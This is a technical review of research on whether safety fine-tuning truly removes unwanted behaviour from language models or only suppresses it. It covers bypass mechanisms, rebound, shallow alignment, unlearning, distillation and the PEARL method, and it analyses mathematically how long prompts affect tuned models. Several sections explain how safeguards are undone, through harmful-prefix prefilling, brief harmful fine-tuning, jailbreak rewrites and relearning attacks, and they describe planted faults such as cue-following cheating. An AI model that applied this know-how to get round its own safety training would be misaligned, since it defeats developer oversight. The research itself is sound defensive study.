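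Both studies simplify toxicity by treating it as a single direction. Yang and colleagues looked at three directions in GPT-2 and found that many neurons promoted one kind of toxic language and discouraged another.

### Wrappers over intact abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about ordinary fine-tuning. They used small networks and artificial tasks, so that they knew which abilities each network had. In one task, a network first learns to count the letter a in a string. The researchers then fine-tune it to count the letter b, using strings that always contain one more b than a. The network could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and add one. The added step is an example of what they call a wrapper.

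Networks with little earlier practice at counting b's learned the wrapper and did well only on strings with one more b than a. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 well-chosen neurons, the networks went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. Further training on counting a's restored perfect accuracy within about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had previously learned to count only b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger weight changes at each step).

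The researchers repeated the comparison with models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop including plot twists. When they used their most effective method, a classifier found twists in 12% of the model's stories, the same rate as for a comparison model that had never been trained on twists. They then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the first model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the comparison model's. After 3,000 steps the figures were 75% and 81%, so the first model's earlier exposure to twists helped it only early in the retraining.

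Wrappers seem to depend on gentle training. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a hundredth or a tenth of the pretraining learning rate. At the higher rate, a probe sometimes found less of the old ability in the network's layers. In one set of networks, the internal computation changed, but only when the higher rate was combined with training strings that lacked the regularity that made the shortcut possible.

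Jain's wrappers are in a few neurons, whereas Lee's offset is spread over the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty causes this difference by discouraging large changes to any one weight. That is possible, but the penalty applies to the model's output probabilities, not its weights, and a network can change a lot internally while its outputs stay close to the original. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the cause is still uncertain.

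### Elasticity

These experiments don't explain why tuning leaves so much in place. Ji, Wang and colleagues propose a reason in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, based on the link between prediction and compression. A model that assigns a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. They treat a tuned model as a single compressor for all its training data, weighting each dataset by its size.

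Suppose that a pretraining set contains a million replies, of which 5% are rude, and a tuning set contains 1,000 replies, none of them rude. In the combined data, 4.995% of replies are rude. A compressor built for the combined data is almost ideal for the pretraining set and poorly suited to the tuning set. Adding a few replies of some third kind barely changes the compressor's performance on the pretraining set, because small changes make little difference near an optimum. Its performance on the tuning set can change much more, because it is far from the optimum there. According to the theorem in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, under certain assumptions about the data, the two change at rates inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets. In this example, performance on the tuning set would change about a thousand times as fast.

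Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the looser one stretches further. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and a dataset corresponds to the stretch. They call this property elasticity and derive from it both resistance, the tendency of models to keep their pretrained distribution, and rebound, the tendency of more thoroughly tuned models to return to it faster.

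The invented example also shows a weakness in the argument. The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data at once. If tuning worked this way, a thousand polite replies would leave the model rude 4.995% of the time, and tuning would be useless. Tuning works in practice because developers train on the pretraining data first and the tuning data afterwards. Unless they mix in old data, the pretraining set affects the second stage's training objective only indirectly, through a KL penalty, if at all. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the theorem applies to a model trained in stages.

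#### Resistance

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on each of three datasets and saved three successive versions of each model per dataset. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The gap was sometimes clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202 for Llama2-7B on general instructions, and sometimes negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 on questions about common misconceptions.

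A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the change was easier to make. The lowest loss any model can reach on a set of texts depends on how predictable the texts are, and the earlier versions' outputs may have been more predictable. All three versions were also taken after fine-tuning had started, so the test didn't include a return to the pretrained model.

#### Rebound

To test for rebound, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe replies to questions. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster after a little negative training and ended lower than those of models with less positive training. The decline then levelled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models among Qwen models with 0.5,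 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also faster in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

A model that starts with a higher score has further to fall, which could explain the faster decline but not the lower final score. Even without elasticity, the final score could be lower because training on 10,000 positive reviews also teaches a model how film reviews are written, which would help it learn from negative ones.

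### A pull, or a short distance

Tuning could be easy to reverse because the pretrained distribution pulls the model back, or only because tuning didn't move the model far. In the second case, the model is like a parked car that has been pushed forward a metre, which is easy to push back even though no spring pulls it. The nearly unchanged weights in GPT-2 and the head start in the story experiment fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

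Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound without any reference to pretraining. They calculate how the probability of a good response changes during a step of fine-tuning, and split the change into a driving force, which depends on the new training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the current model. In the simplest case the rebound force is

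−p₊·C₊ + p₋·C₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the model's probabilities of good and bad responses. C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the different good responses, given that the response is good, and C₋ is the same for bad ones. Both measure how narrow the model's repertoire is. If a model gives a good response 90% of the time and it is always the same refusal, C₊ is 1 and the first term is −0.9. With ten equally likely refusals, C₊ is 0.1 and the term is −0.09.

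The formula follows from how fine-tuning works. Each step moves probability towards the training data and away from the model's current predictions, and the rebound force is the movement away from those predictions. If the new data match the predictions exactly, the two forces cancel and the model does not change. A model therefore tends to move away from its present state when it trains on different data, and in this account nothing pulls it towards the pretrained distribution in particular.

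Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness with four sets of safe responses, ranging from a single stock refusal to answers in ten different styles. Among models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower sets lost it faster during later training, even when that training used general instructions unrelated to safety. In another experiment, they trained models to give bad advice and then good advice, and the bad behaviour disappeared within a few steps. Rebound is therefore not specific to good behaviour, but elasticity would also predict this result because the original models didn't usually give bad advice.

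Another measurement is harder to explain by a pull alone. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B on safe responses and then on unsafe ones until its safety rate was back at the original level. After the longest safety training, the safe training responses still had an average log-probability per token of −1.04, compared with −1.38 in the original model, so the model had not returned to its old distribution. More safety training in the first stage made this difference larger and also made the model faster to retrain. Huang and colleagues regard this as compatible with elasticity but not explained by it. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and they used very low learning rates.

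A model can also recover a behaviour without its weights returning to their earlier values. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights to change their behaviour, then fine-tuned the models. Behaviour recovered, but across 20 runs the fine-tuning cancelled an average of only 0.09% of the edit, and never more than 0.79%. This measure would miss a more complicated reversal, but the result counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply restores the old weights.

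*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that models that had supposedly unlearned something recovered less when retrained on unrelated data than on relevant data. The choice of data should matter little if later training of any kind moved a model back toward its old distribution.

The best evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can pull a model towards its pretrained distribution comes from Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by how much each would change the weights. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters ended up closer to its pretrained version after training on the examples with the largest effect (a KL divergence of 0.51) than after training on those with a moderate effect (0.68). Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time on the first model and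 4.9% on the second.

The data may have caused this movement, though. Bach and colleagues found that the examples calling for large changes were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the long replies that the tuned models preferred. Training on short answers may make a model resemble its pretrained version in style without any pull towards it. They also found that, in the last layer of the Llama model, the examples calling for large changes shifted the weights in the direction of the pretrained model only marginally more than the moderate examples did, with similarities of 0.104 and 0.102. In the middle layers there was no significant difference.

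Together, these results make a short distance the better-supported explanation. However, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model's resistance to relearning depends on which weights an unlearning method changes as well as how far it moves them. A method that changed the weights a behaviour relies on could therefore make the behaviour harder to relearn without moving the model further overall.

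### How a bypass fails

A bypass does not necessarily respond to the gradual build-up of evidence that the mixture view relies on. Whether it activates depends on the internal state that the prompt produces.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, used artificial data in which each request combines a task, such as designing something, with an object, such as a bicycle or a bomb. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and an unlearning method. All three made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe requests, and the model's activations formed separate clusters for requests it treated as safe and requests it treated as unsafe. Jailbreak prompts produced activations closer to those of safe requests, so the weight changes had little effect on them and the model answered as it would a safe request. Experiments on Llama models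 supported this explanation.

One such attack rewrites a request in a format that safety training didn't cover. The rewritten request can be short and may contain no abusive or harmful text that would count as evidence for a bad component. Conversely, a long run of bad text might leave the bypass fully active if the model still classified the final request as unsafe.

A long prompt could overcome some bypasses, but the behaviour would return on a different schedule. Suppose that tuning has lowered the match between the residual stream and a toxic key from 2 to −1, and that each insult in the prompt raises it by 0.25. The first four insults do almost nothing, because the neuron stays inactive until the match is above zero. Its activity grows from the fifth insult onwards. If the insults instead move the stream in a direction unrelated to the key, the neuron will stay inactive however many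 there are.

A sudden rise in bad replies would be consistent with both views, since the mixture formula also concentrates most of the visible change in a few sentences. Measuring the log-odds of a bad reply from the first sentence of the prompt onward, while bad replies are still too rare to show up in samples, would be more informative. A mixture with constant evidence per sentence implies that the log-odds rise steadily from the start, whereas the toxic neuron in the example would contribute nothing until the fifth insult.

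The neuron-level evidence makes a single threshold of this kind less likely for DPO. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-2 the tuned activations of one group of neurons after another, its toxicity score fell from 0.545 to 0.407, 0.216, 0.194 and finally 0.139. A bypass made of many small contributions could also fail in stages, as a prompt disturbed more of them.

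## The view that training can remove a behaviour durably

Most of the evidence for a bypass comes from models tuned with standard methods, and nearly all of it is consistent with the view that training can remove a behaviour durably. On this view, standard methods train a model in only a few of the situations in which it might misbehave, and leave its behaviour elsewhere mostly unchanged. If so, a different kind of training should leave less of the unwanted behaviour to bring back.

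### Safety tuning that reaches only the first few tokens

Tuned models tend to refuse in stock phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a tuned model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they made the base model begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so tuning could make it look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

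Tuning seems to have taken that shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers, and the KL divergence between them was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, making the first few tokens very unlikely makes the whole answer unlikely, even if later predictions stay the same. Anything that gets the model past those tokens then exposes the old behaviour. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Retraining also undid the tuning quickly. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

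Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the responses used in training. People writing example responses for SFT don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF the model learns from its own responses, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there are few bad openings for the reward to penalise.

That doesn't explain why DPO should be shallow, since its training pairs can contain complete harmful responses. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give an explanation that covers both SFT and DPO. Once a response is under way, a base model predicts the next tokens confidently, and confident predictions produce small updates. In SFT, the update to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the update is 95 times larger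 when p is 0.05 than when p is 0.99. The later tokens of a harmful response are also easy to predict from the earlier ones, so DPO has little effect on them either.

Their theorem assumes that p exceeds 1 − ε at all later positions. At the start of tuning, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then below C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. In the two Llama models they measured, however, p settled at around 0.5, which makes the bound C. Real models therefore get a weaker but still substantial training signal at later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes a further imbalance, in which the weights behind early tokens receive gradient from many positions at once because those tokens influence every later prediction.

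If a substantial signal remains, preference tuning should reach deeper into a response when developers organise it differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this effect with a version of DPO that trains in stages. In total, the staged version suppressed unsafe responses about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Over tokens 20 to 100, its average suppression was 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

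### Training a model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose training the model to refuse even after a harmful opening to its answer. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained the model to refuse from the first token, and half the time after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Ordinary instructions in the same training run kept the model helpful.

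After this training, the model gave a harmful reply 2.8% of the time when supplied with five tokens of a harmful answer, down from 42.1%, and 4.5% of the time when supplied with 40 tokens. An automated search for strings that defeat the refusal succeeded on 19.0% of the AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, though in several cases less so than before.

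Qi and colleagues had more success against harmful fine-tuning with a rule that limits how much later training can change the first five tokens of a model's replies. With the rule, a model trained on 100 harmful examples gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without it. The rule works only if whoever does the fine-tuning applies it, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers but can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

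Models may also need to practise recovering from harmful text throughout a response, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues propose inserting harmful passages at various points in a refusal, finding the insertion after which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and training the model to resume refusing from there.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to recover from unsafe reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In half of the safety training prompts, they started the model's reasoning with unsafe reasoning from another model and rewarded it for ending with a safe answer. With harmless requests, they started it with over-cautious reasoning and rewarded helpful answers, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.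 They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 313 harmful requests with unsafe reasoning already in place. It answered safely 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. It also became more helpful on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

A control experiment suggests that the improvement depended on the openings being bad. When Peng and colleagues started the reasoning with safe passages instead, the model did worse than with no passages, presumably because it could earn the reward by simply continuing them.

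### PEARL

He and colleagues combined recovery practice with reinforcement learning and asked whether the result would survive retraining. They worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and made two model organisms from it.

The broad-trigger organism is the one that gave harmful replies to 29.5% of open-ended questions. It learned to do this from fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, although the questions were unrelated to code. The narrow-trigger organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a note that a professor gave E as the answer. Its exploit rate covers only the questions it answers correctly without a cue, and is the share of these on which the cue makes it switch to the wrong option. Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions, 80% of them with a cue, raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

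To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 other questions with cues, paired with sound reasoning and correct answers. No cue sets off the harmful replies, so for those they used 500 general questions with safe answers written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. They compared several methods:

- SFT imitates the good answers.
- Prefix-SFT adapts the remedy of Qi and colleagues: the model sees the opening of a bad response and learns to imitate a correction followed by a good answer.
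- Gradient-ascent unlearning runs ordinary training backwards on bad responses, making them less probable, while training normally on some good ones.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less so.

Their own method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), extends GRPO as follows.

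1. Sample 50 responses to each training prompt from the organism, and keep the bad ones.
2. Optionally, run one pass of SFT on the good answers.
3. Give the current model each prompt three times: once on its own, and twice followed by the opening of a stored bad response, cut at a random point. The cut comes within the first 256 tokens for cheating and the first 40 for harmful replies.
4. Let the model write four or eight continuations from each starting point, and score only what it wrote. For cheating, a correct answer earns +1 and the cued wrong answer −1, and the method ignores other wrong answers. For harmful replies, another model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each continuation, and the rating is rescaled to lie between −1 and +1.
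5. Convert each reward r into an advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the same starting point. Make continuations with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

Suppose that four continuations earn +1, +1, +1 and −1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the good continuations each get an advantage of 0.58 and the bad one gets −1.73. If all four earn +1, every advantage is zero and the rewards give no training signal. Ordinary GRPO reaches this point once suppression begins to work, because nearly every response to a plain prompt is already good. The bad openings in PEARL still produce groups in which some continuations recover and others don't, so the advantages there are not zero.

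The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B. The retraining data came from the examples that had created each fault. For insecure code, 18,000 examples is three passes through the data. GRPO and PEARL began with a pass of SFT in the experiments on harmful replies but not in those on cheating.

| Method | Cheating after suppression | Cheating after 2,000 retraining examples | Harmful replies after suppression | Harmful replies after 2,000 retraining examples | Harmful replies after 18,000 retraining examples |
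|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 35.4% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Original model, never given the fault | 26.1% | – | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |

PEARL comes close to durably removing harmful replies, but it only slows the return of cheating, since the exploit rate still rose roughly tenfold. Prefix-SFT used the same kind of bad openings as PEARL, yet the unwanted behaviour returned much as it did after SFT. Training on bad openings is therefore not enough, and it seems to help if the model has to work out for itself how to recover from them.

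The KL penalty can't be the reason that cheating returned after GRPO, because its strength k was zero in the cheating experiments.

#### Resistance or removal

The original model, in the bottom row of the table, had never learned to give harmful replies in response to insecure code, yet after 18,000 examples it gave them 26.5% of the time. Even the SFT model, which had once had the fault, reached only 14.8%. The suppressed models relearned the fault more slowly than the original model learned it. If suppression had merely hidden the fault, they should have relearned it faster, as the bilingual model did with Korean.

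Retraining thus revealed no hidden fault, but it can't show that the fault is gone. A model that has become resistant to retraining may relearn the fault slowly whether or not its weights still contain the mechanism behind it. PEARL's low figures are better evidence of resistance to insecure code than of removal, though a developer may care more about the resistance.

#### How much of the gain is due to PEARL

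With groups of the same size, PEARL samples three times as many responses as GRPO, so He and colleagues also ran GRPO with the same total of 24 responses per prompt. After 18,000 retraining examples, 12 of 800 replies from this version of GRPO were harmful (1.5%), compared with one of 800 from PEARL (0.12%). GRPO with eight responses per prompt and no SFT pass beforehand ended at 3.2%, about half the figure in the table. Much of GRPO's apparent weakness therefore came from the SFT pass and the smaller number of samples. Fairly ordinary reinforcement learning was also durable, which strengthens the case for durable removal, although it weakens the case for PEARL in particular.

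The results don't seem to depend on the grader or the questions. GPT-4o-mini both rewarded the model during training and graded it afterwards, so PEARL could have fitted the model to that grader's judgments. With the much larger Qwen3-235B as the grader, the rates after 18,000 examples were 13.3% for SFT, 6.5% for GRPO and 0.5% for PEARL. On 48 questions not used in training, PEARL's rate ended at 2.0%.

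He et al. also retrained the models on 6,000 mathematics and coding examples unrelated to either fault. Cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the SFT model and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the PEARL model. Harmful replies did not return after any of the methods they tested.

#### Where PEARL did not win

The result for cheating was different on Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B. After 500 retraining examples, the SFT and PEARL models both cheated about 7.5% of the time, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits from data aimed directly at the cue. That can't be the whole explanation, since SFT had the same kind of data on GPT-OSS-20B and still relapsed further than PEARL. With only two models to compare, it is hard to tell whether size, model family or something else caused the difference.

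Plain GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, leaving the exploit rate at 74.8% and cutting accuracy on questions without cues from 46.8% to 25.1%. Running SFT first prevented this, probably because the model then gave some good answers for the reward to reinforce.

Gradient-ascent unlearning did the most damage. It reduced Qwen3-4B's exploit rate to 0.6%, the lowest of any method, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions with cues correctly. It had stopped choosing the cued option because it had largely stopped giving usable answers, and a low rate of bad behaviour means little if the model no longer works. On GPT-OSS-20B, the method left the exploit rate at 44.7%. When the researchers applied it to the organism's own harmful replies, the rate of such replies rose slightly, from 29.5% to 32.1%. Gradient ascent makes a response less probable but doesn't show the model what to write instead.

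### Erasing a behaviour from the network

Gradient ascent can also leave a model's internal workings nearly intact. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested this by training unlearned models to match the original model's internal activations on the forgotten material. Models unlearned with gradient ascent returned almost to their original accuracy, while those unlearned with a method that alters the activations themselves, including their less prominent components, recovered far less.

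Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, apply the same idea to toxicity, which models pick up in pretraining. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, as DPO does. REPO trains a small classifier to distinguish the two kinds of continuation from the language model's activations at each token, and trains the language model to make those activations indistinguishable. A KL term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model.

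In GPT-2 medium, REPO cut the toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.206 and DPO cut it to 0.224. After fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, the scores rose to 0.294 for REPO and 0.357 for DPO. An automated search for adversarial prompts produced a much larger gap, raising the DPO model's score to 0.660, above the untuned model's, and the REPO model's only to 0.208. In the larger Gemma-2B, the same search raised DPO's score only from 0.244 to 0.269, so the large increase may be specific to GPT-2.

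However, REPO did not erase everything. Sepahvand and colleagues measured the average shift each method produced in the activations, then removed it. In GPT-2 medium, removing the shift raised toxicity to 0.308 in the REPO model and 0.315 in the DPO model, so part of REPO's effect was also an offset of the kind the bypass view describes. In Gemma-2B, it made almost no difference to either model.

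Another approach is to spread refusals across more of the network so that they are harder to disable. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, find the neurons on which a model's refusals depend most, switch them off a few at a time, and use preference tuning to rebuild the refusals in the rest of the network. The resulting models withstood the removal of neurons much better and also resisted many prompt attacks. The method does not try to delete the harmful behaviour, and the researchers treat fine-tuning attacks as outside its scope.

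### Starting again with new weights

The strongest evidence that training can remove something comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs. When Lee and colleagues trained the bilingual model to copy an English-only one, its Korean survived in the weights. A second student, which started from random weights and copied the same teacher, learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. Since the two students ended up with nearly the same outputs, the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from their starting weights.

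Developers rarely have a teacher that never learned the unwanted material, so Lee and colleagues used standard unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. One of these methods trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on Korean text. The student's training also included Korean text, but only with those uninformative predictions to copy. In some cases the students then relearned Korean almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

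The unwanted behaviour has to be well suppressed in the teacher before distillation. In an experiment on arithmetic, the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. One teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. Its student resisted relearning less well than the students of better teachers. A student copies what its teacher does on the distillation texts, so it would also copy any bad behaviour that those texts bring out.

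Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one. Their method, UNDO, replaces the suppressed model's weights θ with

(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where N is random noise, and then repairs the damage by distillation from the suppressed model. With α at zero nothing changes, and with α and β both at one the student starts from scratch. A larger α gave more resistance to relearning and cost more computation. At its strongest setting UNDO was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

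The results on a realistic model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. Relearning slowed, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

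Later work on distillation has also had good results. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that reads images correctly answered 29.3% of questions about material it had been trained to forget, and 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of that material. *DUET* (2026) starts with a teacher model that withholds knowledge only because its prompt tells it to. This instruction lowered the teacher's score on 500 questions from 40.0 to 4.5, but a second prompt designed to reverse the instruction raised it back to 37.6. A student model trained to imitate the instructed teacher, without receiving the instruction itself, still scored low when given the reversing prompt.

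Methods other than distillation can also slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the biology questions in WMDP. After unlearning with a standard preference-based method, the model answered 26% correctly, and retraining on 60 samples raised this to 63%. With the study's added protection, accuracy after the same retraining was 36%.

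All such figures depend on how hard the testers try. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that a model could look robust when retrained on unrelated material, yet recover most of what it had forgotten when the retraining data included the forgotten material. The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. With plain stochastic gradient descent, no model recovered anything after any unlearning method, so a tester who used only that optimiser would have judged every method a success. Lee and colleagues guarded against too weak a test by trying ten learning rates and reporting the one most favourable to relearning.

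### Planted faults and long prompts

PEARL's best results concern a fault that researchers had planted with 6,000 examples. A behaviour that a model learned during pretraining, from many examples in many forms and contexts, may be much harder to remove. The cheating experiment offers a little evidence on this, because the original GPT-OSS-20B already followed the misleading cues 26.1% of the time. SFT, GRPO and PEARL all reduced the rate far below that, so they suppressed some of the model's original tendency as well as the one the researchers had added. The REPO experiments deal with toxicity learned in pretraining, but their retraining used only ten toxic examples.

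He and colleagues also did not test whether a long prompt would bring either fault back. A prompt could bring back a fault even if retraining did not. PEARL trains on openings of at most 256 tokens, each from a single bad response. A long prompt can contain hundreds of complete bad responses, and a model that has learned to abandon a bad response of its own may still continue the pattern they set.

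Peng and colleagues ran the closest thing to such a test. They supplied unsafe reasoning, let the model answer, told it to start again, and supplied unsafe reasoning once more. Over three rounds, the share of unsafe answers rose from 20.8% to 30.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and from 1.3% to 2.6% after recovery training. The recovery-trained model's increase was much smaller in percentage points but larger in log-odds (0.7 against 0.5), so repetition may have affected it at least as much, from a much lower starting point. But its unsafe answers rose only from four to eight, which is too few to tell whether recovery training weakens the effect of each repetition.

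## What the tuning objective implies for long prompts

A long prompt can revive a suppressed component only if tuning left that component some weight, which Wolf and colleagues assume in their proof rather than derive. The KL penalty, which discourages the tuned model from moving away from its starting model, justifies this assumption if a single bounded reward scores each whole text and training reaches the exact optimum. But developers usually reward each response separately. In that case, the same mathematics predicts that the behaviour's log-odds will be lower in the tuned model than in the starting model by a fixed amount, however long the prompt is.

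### The optimum of KL-penalised tuning

Let B be the starting model and r(x) the reward for a text x. Tuning looks for the distribution P that maximises

E_P[ r(x) ] − k · D(P‖B),

which is the average reward of the texts that P produces, minus the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best choice is

P\*(x) = B(x) · exp( r(x)/k ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of B(x)·exp(r(x)/k) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to one.

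The proof takes two lines. Putting the formula for P\* into the definition of KL divergence gives

D(P‖P\*) = log Z − E_P[ r(x) ]/k + D(P‖B),

so the quantity that tuning maximises equals k·( log Z − D(P‖P\*) ). Z doesn't depend on P, and D(P‖P\*) reaches its minimum of zero only at P = P\*, so the maximum is there and nowhere else.

Tuning shifts the log-odds of one text over another by the difference in their rewards divided by k. Suppose that a model's replies are either polite, with a reward of +1, or rude, with a reward of −1, and that 5% are rude before tuning, which is a log-odds of −2.9. If k is 0.5, tuning subtracts 4 from the log-odds, and about one reply in a thousand is rude. If k is 0.1, it subtracts 20, and about one reply in nine billion is rude.

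The optimum thus redistributes the starting model's probabilities. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies, and a text that was impossible before tuning stays impossible. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines the case where each text either passes or fails. As k approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with the failing texts removed and the passing ones in their old proportions. But for any k above zero, every failing text that the starting model could write keeps some probability.

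### One score for a whole text

Korbak and colleagues don't apply their formula to long prompts, but it has a direct consequence for them. Suppose that all rewards lie between a lowest and a highest value, Δ apart. For any text, exp(r(x)/k) is at least its value at the lowest reward. Z is an average of such terms, so it is at most the value at the highest reward. Dividing one by the other gives

P\*(x) ≥ e^(−Δ/k) · B(x)

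for every text x. We can therefore write P\* as w·B + (1 − w)·R, where w = e^(−Δ/k) and R is a proper distribution. The whole starting model is a component of the tuned one, with at least that weight.

With rewards from −1 to +1 and k = 0.1, the floor is e⁻²⁰, or one in 485 million, as in the earlier example of a bad component. If a rude component had a weight of 5% in the starting model, its weight after tuning is at least 5% of e⁻²⁰, so a prompt has to supply 23 nats of evidence for it instead of 20. The true weight is close to the floor when the starting model already earns the highest reward most of the time. In the example with 5% rude replies, it is about 5% above the floor.

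The floor limits how much the two models' predictions can differ. Take a text drawn from B and compare the models' predictions for each token, given the tokens before it. The expected divergences add up to the divergence for the whole text:

Σ E_B[ D( B(next token) ‖ P\*(next token) ) ] = E_B[ log( B(x)/P\*(x) ) ] ≤ log 1/w = Δ/k.

In the example, this total is at most 20 nats, however long the text. Over 10,000 tokens, the average is at most 0.002 nats per token. If the text never ended, the expected divergence per token would have to approach zero, because otherwise the sum would exceed 20 nats.

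In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proves the bound for a component of any mixture and notes that it also limits how often the predictions can be far apart. Here, the expected number of tokens at which some probability differs by more than 0.1 is at most 20/0.1², or 2,000, which is 0.2% of a million-token text. According to *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013), the divergence also fades with probability one, not only on average.

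Suppose a single insult gives a conversation the lowest score. Once a conversation contains an insult, every continuation gets the same reward, so the tuned model continues exactly as the starting model would. If the score is instead the average over N replies, each further insult lowers it by only Δ/N, which shrinks as the conversation grows.

The bound limits the total divergence but doesn't determine where it occurs. If the score depended only on the last of a hundred replies, the whole penalty would fall on that reply, and a prompt containing the first 99 would not weaken the penalty.

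### A score for every response

Most preference tuning does not score whole conversations. In the usual arrangement, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score arrives at the end of each completion. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum for this case. For a prompt x and a response y it is

P\*(y | x) = B(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/k ) / Z(x).

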